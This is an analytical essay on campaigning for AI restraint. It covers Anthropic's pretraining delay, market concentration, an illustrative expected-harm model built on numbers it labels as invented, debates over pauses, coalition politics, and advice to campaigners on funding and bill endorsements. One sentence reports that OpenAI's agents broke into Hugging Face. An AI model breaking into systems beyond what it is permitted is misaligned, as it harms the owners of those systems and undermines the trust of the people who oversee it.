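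Alexander is more persuasive about a permanent stop by one company, unless control is hopeless or building the technology is simply wrong, as some of his opponents believe. Irving is more persuasive about a short pause with a known end, because the company would lose only a few weeks of its lead, and losing the lead is Alexander's main objection. In the wider dispute, Mowshowitz similarly thinks extreme versions of SURA could harm Plan C but expects reasonable ones to help it on balance.

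### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic provided a small test on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next flagship model from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic was also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, and had barred any new model that advanced the frontier from helping to build later ones for 14 days, except in safety work.

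A good deal of work continued. UA.News reports that Amodei acknowledged in the notes to his essay that smaller-scale research was still going on and would make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it. Anthropic had also released two new models on 9 November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, with Mythos restricted to vetted organisations. Its head of product management for research told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing".

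Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and are usually no more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, six weeks is about 12% to 23% of the lead over China. It looks smaller compared with Anthropic's own acceleration. According to the Associated Press, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that worked at double speed for 46 weeks and stopped for the other six would still make 77% more progress than the year before.

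Some critics on social media suspected that Anthropic had missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as restraint. The company's share prospectus, published in late October, is some evidence against that, because Anthropic had already disclosed in it a postponement of more than a month and explained this as a way to protect the new model from theft. Earlier evidence is harder to find for the other reason Amodei gave in November, improving alignment. Investors weren't troubled by the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, according to the Associated Press, a bigger rise than Gupta reported.

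No rival is known to have matched the delay. OpenAI responded within hours with its proposal for limits on superintelligence, rather than a delay of its own. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*, on the day Anthropic listed its shares, that in the weeks before the essay OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Google had released Hydrogen and Neon. Companies plan releases like these months ahead, so they can hardly have been responses to Anthropic, but they do show that the competition hadn't eased.

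Anthropic followed only part of Irving's plan, so its delay doesn't show that the plan has failed. It defined the delay for itself and moved engineers to safety work, as he recommends, but it gave its rivals no date by which to match the delay. Amodei made any extension depend on whether Anthropic was satisfied with its own progress on safety by January, not on whether OpenAI or Google stopped.

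## Comparing advocacy with no advocacy

Only outcomes that would have been different without advocacy count for or against a campaign. Nobody can observe what would have happened without advocacy, because people have campaigned for restraint throughout the years when AI became powerful.

Anyone comparing advocacy with no advocacy also has to decide whose advocacy to exclude from the baseline. Amodei's September essay, for example, called for a slowdown. A historian asking whether the whole movement did any good should count the essay as part of the movement. But a donor deciding whether to fund a protest group should include it in the baseline, since Amodei will keep writing essays whether or not the donor gives.

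### What would probably happen anyway

The market for AI models is already highly concentrated. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on business spending, estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses pay to use models inside their own software, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%. Competition authorities measure concentration by squaring each company's share and adding the squares. These three companies alone bring the total to at least 4,067, up from 2,770, and a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated under American merger guidelines.

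Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has some reason to make Anthropic look strong, and these market shares leave out consumers. But the direction of the change is hard to dispute. No American law limited the pace of AI development that year.

Computing power is spread more widely among AI developers than revenue is. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide enough that Google DeepMind could have been using more than OpenAI. Together, the five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

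Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of that computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent most of what they use. So the cloud companies may have the most control over the industry, though few campaigners for restraint talk about them.

It is less clear that the leading model companies will stay ahead. Google lost more than half of its share in a year. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that prices per token, the unit of text AI companies charge for, fell 21% in a month and that new competitors were arriving. *Anthropic's IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (Bloomberg Opinion, 2026) cites a survey of 200 companies which found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handled more than a third of the tokens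 businesses used, up from 23% a year before. Menlo puts their share of usage at only 19%, but also finds it rising. Open-weight models still account for only 4% of revenue.

Without advocacy, therefore, a few companies would dominate the market but could still lose it. A law that locked in today's ranking would do extra harm, and a campaign that helped pass it would deserve some of the blame for that, but not for the concentration that already exists.

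AI companies would lobby even if nobody campaigned for restraint. OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws in early 2025, long before its chief executive endorsed pacing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a subtler approach of insisting that legislators wait for strong evidence of harm. Evidence matters, but tobacco companies used the same demand to delay regulation for years, and it works especially well when the companies hold most of the evidence. Without campaigners, companies would face less opposition to these requests.

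Without advocacy, accidents and attacks would still create some demand for rules. OpenAI's agents would presumably have broken into Hugging Face even if there had been no protests in San Francisco. Legislators would then have written a response with help from the companies' lawyers and less pressure from critics. The chance that companies capture the rules is well above zero without a campaign, and it could even be higher than with a strong one.

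Campaigners have also had little effect on China's position so far. China's best models are about seven months behind the best American ones when comparing public releases, or perhaps nine months when including models that American companies haven't released. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the computing power in leading AI chips, and that share is falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, though they rent more abroad. Large sales of American chips to China could remove most of the US lead, and the officials who approved the H200 for export weren't trying to slow AI down. If China leads in 2029, that alone won't show that restraint advocacy was the cause.

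### The expected-harm calculation

The method is to estimate how likely each possible outcome is with and without advocacy, multiply the change advocacy makes in each probability by that outcome's harm, and add up the results. A negative total means that advocacy reduces expected harm.

The numbers in this example are invented. "Captured rules" are rules that mainly serve the largest companies while development continues. The harm scale has no units, and higher numbers mean more harm.

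| Outcome | Harm | Chance without advocacy | Chance with advocacy | Change in expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestrained race | 10 | 80% | 60% | −2.00 |
| Captured rules | 11 | 12% | 22% | +1.10 |
| US-only slowdown | 12 | 3% | 8% | +0.60 |
| Verified global stop | 4 | 5% | 10% | +0.20 |
| Total | | 100% | 100% | −0.10 |

Advocacy lowers expected harm slightly, from 9.88 to 9.78, even though it makes captured rules nearly twice as likely and a US-only slowdown more than twice as likely. But if captured rules have a harm of 12 instead of 11, expected harm is exactly 10.00 with or without advocacy.

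Comparing each outcome with the race shows why. Moving one percentage point of probability from the race to captured rules worsens the result by 0.01, and moving it to a US-only slowdown worsens it by 0.02. Moving it to a global stop improves the result by 0.06. One more point of probability on a global stop therefore offsets six points on captured rules or three on a US-only slowdown. In the example, advocacy gains 0.30 from the global stop and loses 0.10 on each of the two feared outcomes.

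Any one of the following changes would eliminate the gain. When a change alters the probability of one outcome, the probability of the race shifts by the opposite amount to keep the total at 100%.

| Input | In the example | Where advocacy gains nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of captured rules | 11 | 12 |
| Harm of a US-only slowdown | 12 | 14 |
| Harm of a global stop | 4 | 6 |
| Rise in the chance of a global stop | 5 points | 3.3 points |
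| Rise in the chance of captured rules | 10 points | 20 points |

Nobody knows these inputs accurately enough to answer the question. A gain of 0.10 is about 1% of the total, and a reasonable person could put the harm of captured rules anywhere from 8 to 14. So the example isn't evidence that advocacy helps, but it does show what people are disagreeing about when they disagree on whether advocacy helps or harms.

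People who disagree about whether advocacy helps are often disagreeing about how harmful the race is. Captured rules and a US-only slowdown both leave somebody racing, so their harm should rise and fall with the race's. Suppose two people agree on every probability in the table, including the chance of captured rules, and both put the harm of a global stop at 4. One thinks AI is much more dangerous than the other does, and puts the race at 20, captured rules at 21 and a US-only slowdown at 22. On those numbers, advocacy reduces expected harm by 0.60. The more optimistic person puts them at 5, 6 and 7, and advocacy then increases expected harm by 0.15.

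With advocacy, the probability of captured rules rises from 12% to 22%, but among the worlds in which anyone restrains AI at all, the share with captured rules falls from 60% to 55%. Both comparisons are accurate, so a critic could cite the first to suggest that the campaign feeds capture, and a campaigner could answer with the second.

### Whether captured rules are worse than none

Captured rules do the most direct harm when they block better ones. For example, a weak federal law would do this if it overrode the audits Illinois requires.

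Captured rules could also use up public attention. Legislators who have passed an AI safety law can tell voters that they have dealt with AI. Some people make a similar argument for delaying a pause, which *AI pause the case for ASAP* describes as a belief in a limited stock of "pausing credit". On this view, a movement that uses its credit early won't have it later, and the public may turn against AI safety altogether if nothing terrible happens. The essay finds this questionable. American concern about nuclear weapons did fade after the test-ban treaty of 1963, but protests against AI continued after the White House accord.

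Another possible harm is concentrated power. If building advanced AI requires a licence that only three companies can obtain, those companies gain influence over everyone who depends on the technology, including the government. This harm is real but hard to weigh, because a small number of developers is also easier to inspect, and fewer of them could cause a catastrophe by accident. Someone mainly worried about extinction might therefore see part of the concentration as a benefit, though someone mainly worried about democracy wouldn't.

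However, even a weak rule can give legislators something to strengthen later. It may create inspectors who know how the companies work, records of what went wrong, or a legal power that is little used at first. Casper and his co-authors want early AI rules to find and document risks so that later rules have evidence behind them. They aren't defending captured rules, but even a law that industry had softened could require incident reports that legislators could read.

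Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made a related argument in 2023 about companies' voluntary safety policies. He expected that governments would require at least what companies had already accepted if the public wanted strict regulation, and that the voluntary standards would be better than nothing if it didn't. That is reasonable if governments can still require more, but an industry bill that overrides stricter laws prevents them from doing so.

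The calculation can include the chance that captured rules later improve. Suppose captured rules have a harm of 12 if they never improve, and 4 if governments later build them up into a verified global stop. With a one-in-eight chance of improvement, the average harm is 11, as in the example. With a one-in-four chance, it is 10, and captured rules are no worse than the race. However, an unrestrained race could also end in good rules, and its harm of 10 should already include that chance. The comparison therefore depends on whether captured rules make good ones more likely than the race would.

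By that standard, the White House accord looks harmless or slightly useful. It overrides no law, and it should produce auditors and internal teams that a later law could use. Anthropic's October draft is harder to judge. The federal government could have built on its reporting duties and court procedure, but states could not have passed their own laws in the same areas. That probably makes the draft worse than no federal law unless Congress improves it quickly.

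### Barnett on pauses that never end

Some of the best-developed warnings about restraint advocacy come from people who worry that it will succeed too well. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett, who has since co-founded the AI company Mechanize, put the chance of an effectively indefinite AI pause at between 10% and 50%. By this he meant legal restrictions with no fixed end that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He thought it could happen in three ways:

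- Governments write an indefinite ban into law.
- They impose a temporary pause and keep extending it.
- They regulate so strictly that the result is the same as a ban, which is how he sees American nuclear power.

Barnett feared that others, such as workers protecting their jobs or people who prefer things as they are, would hijack a temporary pause. This would be co-optation from the opposite direction, in which the demand for a pause outlasts its purpose because too many other groups support it. He also thought a pause would tend to be prolonged. Nobody can prove that an advanced AI is safe, and the longer a pause lasts, the more unused computing power builds up and the bigger the jump in capability when it ends. Governments would expect that jump and hesitate to end the pause.

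Barnett's example of a temporary measure that stuck is Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011, which turned into a complete phase-out. The example is weaker than it seems, because Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002 and had only postponed the closures in 2010, so the moratorium returned the country to its earlier plan. Barnett also lists pauses that scientists or governments soon lifted, such as the 1974 moratorium on some genetic engineering. The US government's suspension of Anthropic's best models in June 2026 lasted less than three weeks.

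He expects the harm to be large. As computing gets cheaper and training methods improve, more people could afford to build dangerous AI, so a ban that lasted for decades would need intrusive surveillance and perhaps something like a world government. Delay also means more deaths if AI would have cured diseases. About 0.7% of people die each year. On the extreme assumption that AGI would end death from illness and old age as soon as it arrived, a one-year pause would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive. A ten-year pause would have to cut it by about seven points, and the later years of a pause probably help less than the first.

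Nora Belrose made both parts of this case in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), arguing that a global pause probably won't happen and that, if it did, the machinery to enforce it would make permanent global tyranny unacceptably likely. In the example, the first claim means advocacy adds less to the chance of a global stop, and the second means the stop does more harm. If advocacy adds four points instead of five and the harm is 5.5 instead of 4, these small changes together make advocacy do more harm than good, although neither would alone.

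One reader called *AI pause will likely backfire* a straw man because it argued against a temporary pause by a few countries, whereas campaigners had proposed a stop-gap while governments built international rules. Another participant couldn't see the difference, and in practice there may be none until the rules are in place. A reader of Barnett's essay thought that global totalitarianism was extremely unlikely and that people and states would almost certainly abandon a pause before accepting it. If so, the pause Barnett describes would fail rather than last forever.

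Katja Grace, whose organisation AI Impacts ran the survey of AI researchers that Scott Alexander cites, goes further in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She thinks the stakes of stopping AI too much are tiny compared with those of failing to stop dangerous AI soon. She compares the fear of never restarting to that of someone on fire who won't let her put it out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that future people will still want AI if it is as good as its supporters say, and can decide for themselves. This answers the simplest version of Barnett's worry well, in which society just forgets to restart, but works less well against a police state that has its own reasons to keep the pause going. It also won't persuade anyone who doubts that AI is dangerous.

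The example can include Barnett's objection as a higher average harm from global stops, without adding a new outcome. If a quarter of global stops became permanent and had a harm of 12, while the rest stayed at 4, the average would be 6 and advocacy would gain nothing. At 10%, the lower end of Barnett's range, advocacy would still reduce average harm, even if that figure is read as the share of global stops that never end.

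### Karnofsky on badly made pauses

Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause. He thought that if people developed very advanced AI soon, the chance of misaligned AI running the world, or something similarly bad, was between 10% and 90%. He was less sure about campaigning for a pause, because he expected a campaign to produce a partial pause. He disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

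He described several ways a partial pause could go wrong. Some countries might pause while researchers moved to others. Governments might ban large training runs but still allow better algorithms, better use of existing models and more chips, which would make progress extraordinarily fast after the pause. Rules full of loopholes might stop the most careful people while the least careful carried on. The public might also decide that campaigners had raised a false alarm.

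He thought a partial pause would probably be good if it took the form of an American law against training models larger than the current best and had broad public support, even with weak enforcement and no sign of an international agreement. He reasoned that the law would show other countries that the US took the danger seriously. But he thought a patchily enforced executive order that the next president would probably cancel would be bad. He said he wasn't confident about either judgement.

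This affects the estimated harm of a US-only slowdown. The example sets it at 12, assuming that China races ahead. If Karnofsky is right about the better kind, the figure might be 9, and advocacy would then reduce expected harm by 0.25 instead of 0.10. But his optimism depends on the law helping to bring about an international agreement. Neither Washington nor Beijing has shown much interest in a limit, and in 2026 China is a closer rival than it was when he wrote.

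The June suspension of Anthropic's models is the nearest thing to a test. It was an executive action that restrained one company and came without a plan for China. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, the podcaster Liron Shapira admitted most of this at the time. He called the suspension "a clown show" with bad motives, but welcomed it because nobody could say any longer that governments were unable to stop an AI model. One of his hosts, Prakash Narayanan, agreed that technology companies had been deluded in thinking they were untouchable. But he thought such unstructured action looked selective and would make people in the industry mistrust the government.

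Both effects seem to have occurred. The suspension showed that a government could act within days, but it also gave Anthropic a respectable reason to seek limits on that power in its October draft. Careless use of a power can lead to tighter limits on it, which campaigners who cheer every restriction tend to miss.

### Hanson on regulation

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that a pause would accomplish much even if governments meant well. He argued in 2026 that people who tried to pause or slow big changes have "typically just blocked change indefinitely". He also sees little reason to think researchers are close to dramatic gains in controlling AI, so there may be nothing to wait for. The number of countries and companies that can afford to make, buy or rent powerful AI is rising fast, so any limit would have to cover more of them each year. Hanson would rather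 hold people and companies liable for the damage their AI does.

Hanson's conclusion depends on an unusual view of the stakes. He thinks AI is unlikely to kill all humans soon, and he would highly value a successful civilisation of AIs even if it included no people. Most campaigners would reject the second opinion outright. He would score the race low on the harm scale, as the optimist does, and the calculation then comes out against advocacy whether or not regulation works.

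But his practical points don't depend on his values. In the most interesting reply to them, a reader agreed that brilliant new insights were unlikely, but expected nearly half of the risk from an unregulated race to come from foolish mistakes that hurried companies could avoid with what they already know. On that view, slowing down helps even if nobody discovers anything. Other readers pointed out that governments have largely controlled nuclear weapons without a world government. The response was that nobody can build a nuclear bomb at home, whereas small AI experiments need only a gaming computer.

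Liability is a good remedy for harms that a company can pay for. But no company could compensate everyone after a catastrophe, and a court ruling afterward would come too late for some kinds of damage. Insurance would help with moderate harms but hardly at all with the worst ones.

The economist John Cochrane shares Hanson's general distrust of regulators and would rely on competition and the rule of law. A reader of *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI* agreed that regulation would probably go badly, but preferred an international pause because it demands less technical competence from governments. This is a good argument for a simple rule over a complicated one, but it is weaker than it sounds because a pause isn't simple. MIRI's draft treaty is fairly long, and a pause needs a definition of what is paused, a register of chips, and inspectors who can recognise a disguised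 training run.

### Why the two feared outcomes pull apart

A rule that makes either entrenchment or a Chinese lead more likely often makes the other less likely, yet critics who warn of both usually count them as separate reasons to oppose advocacy. The table shows three rules that apply only in the US, assuming that an American company is six months behind the leader and that Chinese developers are nine months behind and working at full pace.

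| US-only rule | American follower | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Licences that only the leaders can get | Can't catch up | Stay about nine months behind |
| Half pace for every company | Needs 12 months instead of six to reach the leader's present level | Catch up in 18 months |
| A ceiling at the leaders' present level | Catches up in six months | Catch up in nine months, then go ahead |

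Of the three rules, the licence is the worst for competition and the best for the American lead, and the ceiling is the reverse. Only the half-pace rule makes both problems worse, but it weakens competition more slowly than the licence does and erodes the American lead more slowly than the ceiling does.

The ceiling causes this conflict because it lets every follower catch up, including those in other countries. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. The first, which they call the access effect, is that more developers can afford to reach any given capability. The second is that the developers with the most computing power can reach capabilities that nobody had before, so they stay ahead. A ceiling blocks the second effect for the companies it binds, but not the first.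 Pilz and colleagues weren't writing about a US ceiling, but their model implies that the access effect would help companies in Shanghai as well as start-ups in San Francisco, and that only the start-ups would have to stop at the ceiling.

A short ceiling could reduce the conflict. With the table's numbers, if the government lifted the ceiling after six months, the American follower would have caught up while Chinese developers were still three months behind. Chinese developers would be further behind if their progress depends heavily on copying American models. American followers also have more computing power. OpenAI used an estimated 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, two or three times what all Chinese companies owned, and even SpaceXAI used about a third as much as OpenAI. But a six-month ceiling would use up two-thirds of a nine-month lead, and campaigners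 who want time for safety research generally want more than six months.

The conflict also limits the probabilities a critic can assign. In the example, advocacy adds 15 points to the two feared outcomes together. Advocacy would reduce expected harm by 0.15 if all 15 went to captured rules, but would leave it unchanged if they all went to a US-only slowdown. A critic who is confident that the largest companies will write the rules should put most of the points on captured rules, because those companies don't want to be overtaken by DeepSeek, and their influence would make a long American slowdown less likely.

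A ceiling that also bound China would stop Chinese developers from overtaking the American leaders, but they could still catch up while the leaders waited. A verified global stop therefore ends the American lead too. People who regard parity with China as a serious loss should give the global stop a harm above 4, and at 6 or higher the example no longer favors advocacy.

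## What campaigners can do to lower the risk

A campaign can decide whose money to take, whom to march with and what to endorse, even though it can't control what Congress or Beijing does. It should make most of these decisions before any company makes an offer, because offers usually come with a deadline and people tend to find reasons to accept an offer they have just received.

### Money and staff

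Campaigners who take money from AI companies risk losing it, because a company can stop paying. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that began with grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google, IBM and Microsoft, treats its main corporate funding as general support that a donor can't tie to a project, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. This makes it harder for a company to buy a particular report, but the company can still decline to renew. A group that wanted to halt its funders' main business would presumably lose all of those funders.

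Other nonprofits have stricter rules. CFG's *Our funding* says that the European think tank accepts no primary funding from companies or governments, and none at all from political parties. Full Fact's *Donation refusal policy* commits the British fact-checking charity to naming everyone who gives more than £25,000 a year. A campaign could adopt both rules and ask donors what shares they own, since some of the largest funders of AI safety own part of Anthropic. Refusing these donors would rule out much of the available money, including from people who fund Anthropic's strongest opponents. A campaign would lose less funding by publishing their holdings and capping how much of its budget any one donor provides.

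Refusing industry money still leaves a campaign much smaller. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million, a hundred times the $200,000 grant to PauseAI US listed in Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026). That grant would cover PauseAI US's salaries for about nine months at the earlier rate of $260,000 a year given in *AMA PauseAI US needs money*. PauseAI UK told potential donors that it had only about three months of money left, even at its minimum level of spending.

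A group that close to closing will find it hard to turn down a donor, so savings may protect its independence better than a written policy. In 2021, the Future of Life Institute received a donation from Vitalik Buterin that its *Finances* page calls "large and unconditional". The institute did little fundraising in 2025 and covered the shortfall from its reserves. Few campaigns will get a gift like that, and those that live on the institute's grants depend on the institute.

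PauseAI UK lets donors stay anonymous to the public, because much of the money it is offered comes with that condition. It asks anyone giving more than £10,000 where the money came from, whether they are acting for someone else, and whether they have a major financial interest in AI. Its board then decides whether to accept the money. The group's worries include an investor who wants it to target a competitor and an AI company hoping for regulatory capture. But the board consists of long-standing PauseAI members, so outsiders have to trust its judgment. Letting an independent accountant inspect the donor list would help, though the group would have to pay a fee and might lose a few donors.

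Former employees of AI companies are valuable recruits because they know how the companies work. A campaign can ask them to disclose any shares they still hold and to stay out of decisions about their old employer. People who leave campaigns for AI companies are a bigger problem, since a leader who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to go easy on it long before applying. Leaders could agree to report job talks immediately and to give up any role in negotiations until the talks end. Some good candidates will refuse those terms, particularly when the campaign pays much less than a company would.

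### Allies

The London march of February 2026 shows how a broad coalition can attract more people. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group co-founded by Frieda Lurken, who also helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, attendance peaked at about 300, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. Some marchers feared extinction, while others were illustrators who objected to AI companies copying their work, or people worried about data centres' water use. One musician wanted a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses of AI, which a government could grant without slowing the development of AGI.

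One participant in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, an online discussion, thought that a coalition of everyone who dislikes AI would target things like image generators, which have little to do with extinction, or accidentally entrench the largest companies. Barnett (2022), in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, argued that the wrong rules could be very hard to replace. His example was a copyright law that allowed AI training only on freely licensed material, which would also deprive safety researchers of data. Such a law could also favour large companies if it let them buy licences that a start-up couldn't afford.

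On the other side, *We are fighting a shared battle* argues that extinction and more immediate harms call for broadly similar actions, so people who disagree about the harms should still work together. That is true of some actions. A limit on training new models would help both the illustrators and the people who fear extinction, but a fund to pay illustrators would help only the illustrators. Before joining forces, a campaign should ask what its ally would settle for. It should also be realistic about its own strength, because if campaigners worried about extinction are too weak to stop a coalition from dropping their demand, they are probably too weak to pass a law without one.

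Campaigners' largest potential ally is the movement against data centres. Common Dreams' *Elevating Data Center Activism for the 2028 Election* reports that local opponents disrupted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first four months of 2026, and that New York's governor had imposed a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres by July. The share of Americans who would support a data centre near their home fell from 43% to 21% in eight months.

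But a moratorium on new data centres leaves the existing ones running, which favours the companies that own them. If every state copied New York, American computing power would stop growing while China's continued to grow. So this alliance could help entrench AI companies and give China the lead, unless the campaign supports its allies on local pollution and electricity bills without itself demanding a national moratorium.

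Campaigners' potential allies in labour are also divided. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes how construction unions want to build data centres while many white-collar workers oppose them. In Portside's *It’s Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), Stephen Lerner urges unions to join the opponents. The Jacobin article argues that construction unions could bargain with AI companies over safety and jobs. But such a bargain would let the data centres go ahead.

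The most successful coalition on AI so far had only one demand. In 2025 Democratic legislators, dozens of Republican governors and attorneys general, the House Freedom Caucus and more than 140 civil society groups all wanted Congress to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that the Senate removed it by 99 votes to one. The members didn't need to agree on what the states should do next, and everyone could see whether they had won. Campaigners can repeat this approach by signing joint statements on particular bills without merging their platform with anyone else's. They will have to rebuild the coalition each time, and it is harder to unite people behind a new law than against one.

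Borrowing other groups' causes can also damage a campaign's credibility. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* accuses the "anti-AI coalition" of surveying people to find whichever message turns them against AI, though it expresses respect for those who sincerely fear extinction. A campaign can avoid this charge by using only arguments it would still make if they polled badly, which means giving up some effective ones.

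### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

Campaigners often hope that demanding a complete stop will make milder proposals look reasonable. Sociologists call a movement's more extreme groups its radical flank, and several experiments have tested how these groups affect support for the rest of the movement.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with a total of 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants first read about a group whose aims and tactics the researchers varied separately. In the climate experiment, the group wanted to end fossil fuel use either within a year or over 15 years, and its members either marched peacefully or damaged property and threw stones at cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

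When one group used radical tactics, average support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69 to 73 in the climate experiment, which used a different scale. Both gains were small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. In the animal rights experiment, the group using radical tactics lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained. Radical aims had no clear effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment.

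This weakens the theory that demanding a stop helps moderates, because PauseAI's aims are radical but its marches are peaceful. However, the experiments measured public opinion of a group, and a legislator choosing between an audit bill and a ban might react differently. The results are also a poor argument for violence, which would hurt people and discredit whoever used it. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that showing people the two groups in quick succession may have exaggerated the contrast, and that opponents might persuade the public that the groups are the same.

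Other studies partly agree. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave participants invented newspaper articles about protests. In their British experiment, with 485 participants and protests about university catering, a radical flank increased support for the moderates. In their American experiment, with 455 participants and a campaign against fracking, it reduced support for the radicals. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* describes surveys of 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway around London in 2022. People who became more aware of the blockade also became more supportive of the moderate group Friends of the Earth. But among people who hadn't identified with the movement beforehand, whom a campaign most needs to persuade, greater awareness went with less support for climate policies.

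Moderates can gain support by openly criticising radicals. *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that this increased support for moderate climate activists. An AI campaign could therefore condemn violence and threats promptly and by name. Condemning a group that had only blocked a road would be riskier, because it might offend allies from the climate movement.

### How exactly to word the demand

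Vague demands attract more signatures than precise ones, but they make a substitute harder to recognise. Campaigners can compare wordings by asking whether an official could claim that the White House accord had met them.

| Demand | Who might sign | Does the accord meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Develop tools for pacing AI, as in the July 2026 letter | Executives, and even people who oppose slowing down now | An official could say so, by pointing to the companies' meetings on standards |
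| Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe | Most people who fear it | No, but an official could redefine the word |
| Ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations | People willing to accept a low ceiling | No |

A precise demand also goes out of date. PauseAI had to replace GPT-4 as its reference point, and a limit on the number of operations used in training becomes weaker as training methods improve. Experts who agree on the goal will still argue about where to set the limit.

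A campaign can reduce this conflict by putting a short demand on its placards and publishing alongside it a longer test of what would meet that demand. The test should specify who must stop, what they must stop doing, when the limit begins, who checks it and what would end it. It should also list in advance some measures that don't count, such as voluntary pledges or audits that nobody outside the company can read. However, some people who would have signed the short version will decline after reading the long one.

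Campaigners can also word their demand to lower the risk of helping China. They could ask for a US limit that begins on the day inspectors confirm an equivalent Chinese one, but that would give Beijing a veto and Washington an excuse to do nothing. A group that wants the US to go first could instead ask for a six-month halt that lapses unless China joins. That would shorten the American lead by at most six months.

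### Whether to endorse a partial offer

Campaigners who refuse every partial offer may end up with no law at all. After SB 1047 was vetoed, holding out for it would have meant going without SB 53, the milder law California got instead. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, SB 53 requires large developers to report security incidents within 15 days and follow whistleblower protection rules, with possible fines for violations.

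But a compromise can become the starting point for the next negotiation. The $1 billion threshold in Anthropic's October draft came from California law, and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes the similarity to SB 53. Legislators had accepted that figure to get a disclosure law passed, and the draft used it to set when Washington could stop a dangerous model. A campaign that endorses a compromise should therefore say which parts it considers temporary and ask for a date on which legislators must review them.

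A campaign should also endorse the text of a bill rather than a summary of it. In 2025, senators shortened a proposed ban on state AI laws from ten years to five and tried to exempt laws on matters such as children's online safety. Obsolete reports that the amendment seemingly failed to protect the laws its drafters meant to exempt. A campaign can guard against this by publishing a letter that supports the bill as it stood on a given date and lists the changes that would end that support. It would need a lawyer to do this, and legislators may prefer allies who make fewer demands.

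Campaigners can sometimes get a better offer from a company by withholding support. After criticism of its October draft bill, Anthropic promised to revise the section on state powers, reconsider the damage threshold, and propose ways to stop companies from shopping for lenient evaluators, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). But legislators had complained as well as campaigners, and a company gives up very little by promising to revise a bill.

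### A company offers to support a bill

Suppose that in January 2027 a large AI company offers to support a federal safety bill if a campaign stops demanding a halt to AGI. The bill resembles Anthropic's draft, with some of the promised revisions.

The campaign should first estimate how much the company's support would reduce expected harm. On the earlier harm scale, an unrestrained race scores 10 and a verified global stop scores 4. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the bill would reduce the harm of the race to 9, and that the company's support would raise the bill's chance of passing from 25% to 40%. That support would reduce expected harm by 0.15. Each percentage point off the chance of a global stop adds 0.06 to expected harm, so the campaign should refuse the deal if its silence would lower that chance by more than 2.5 points. Permanent silence might easily do that, but silence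 for a few months probably wouldn't. If the bill would make things worse than the race, the campaign should oppose it whatever the company offers.

The comparison also depends on what else Congress might pass. thezvi objected to Anthropic's draft partly because it accepted a compromise from the summer, even though opinion had since moved towards safety and Congress was about to change hands. Republicans then lost heavily in the November elections. A campaign negotiating in January should compare the offer with what the new Congress could pass, given that President Trump can still veto its bills.

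In return for any concession, the campaign should ask the company to:

- provide the full text before the campaign says anything in public;
- endorse that text in writing, and publicly oppose amendments that weaken it;
- stop its trade associations from lobbying against the bill, or leave them;
- accept the features that make a rule less protective of large companies, above all government-assigned evaluators and no override of stricter state laws;
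- do something straight away that needs no law, such as publishing its evaluators' reports.

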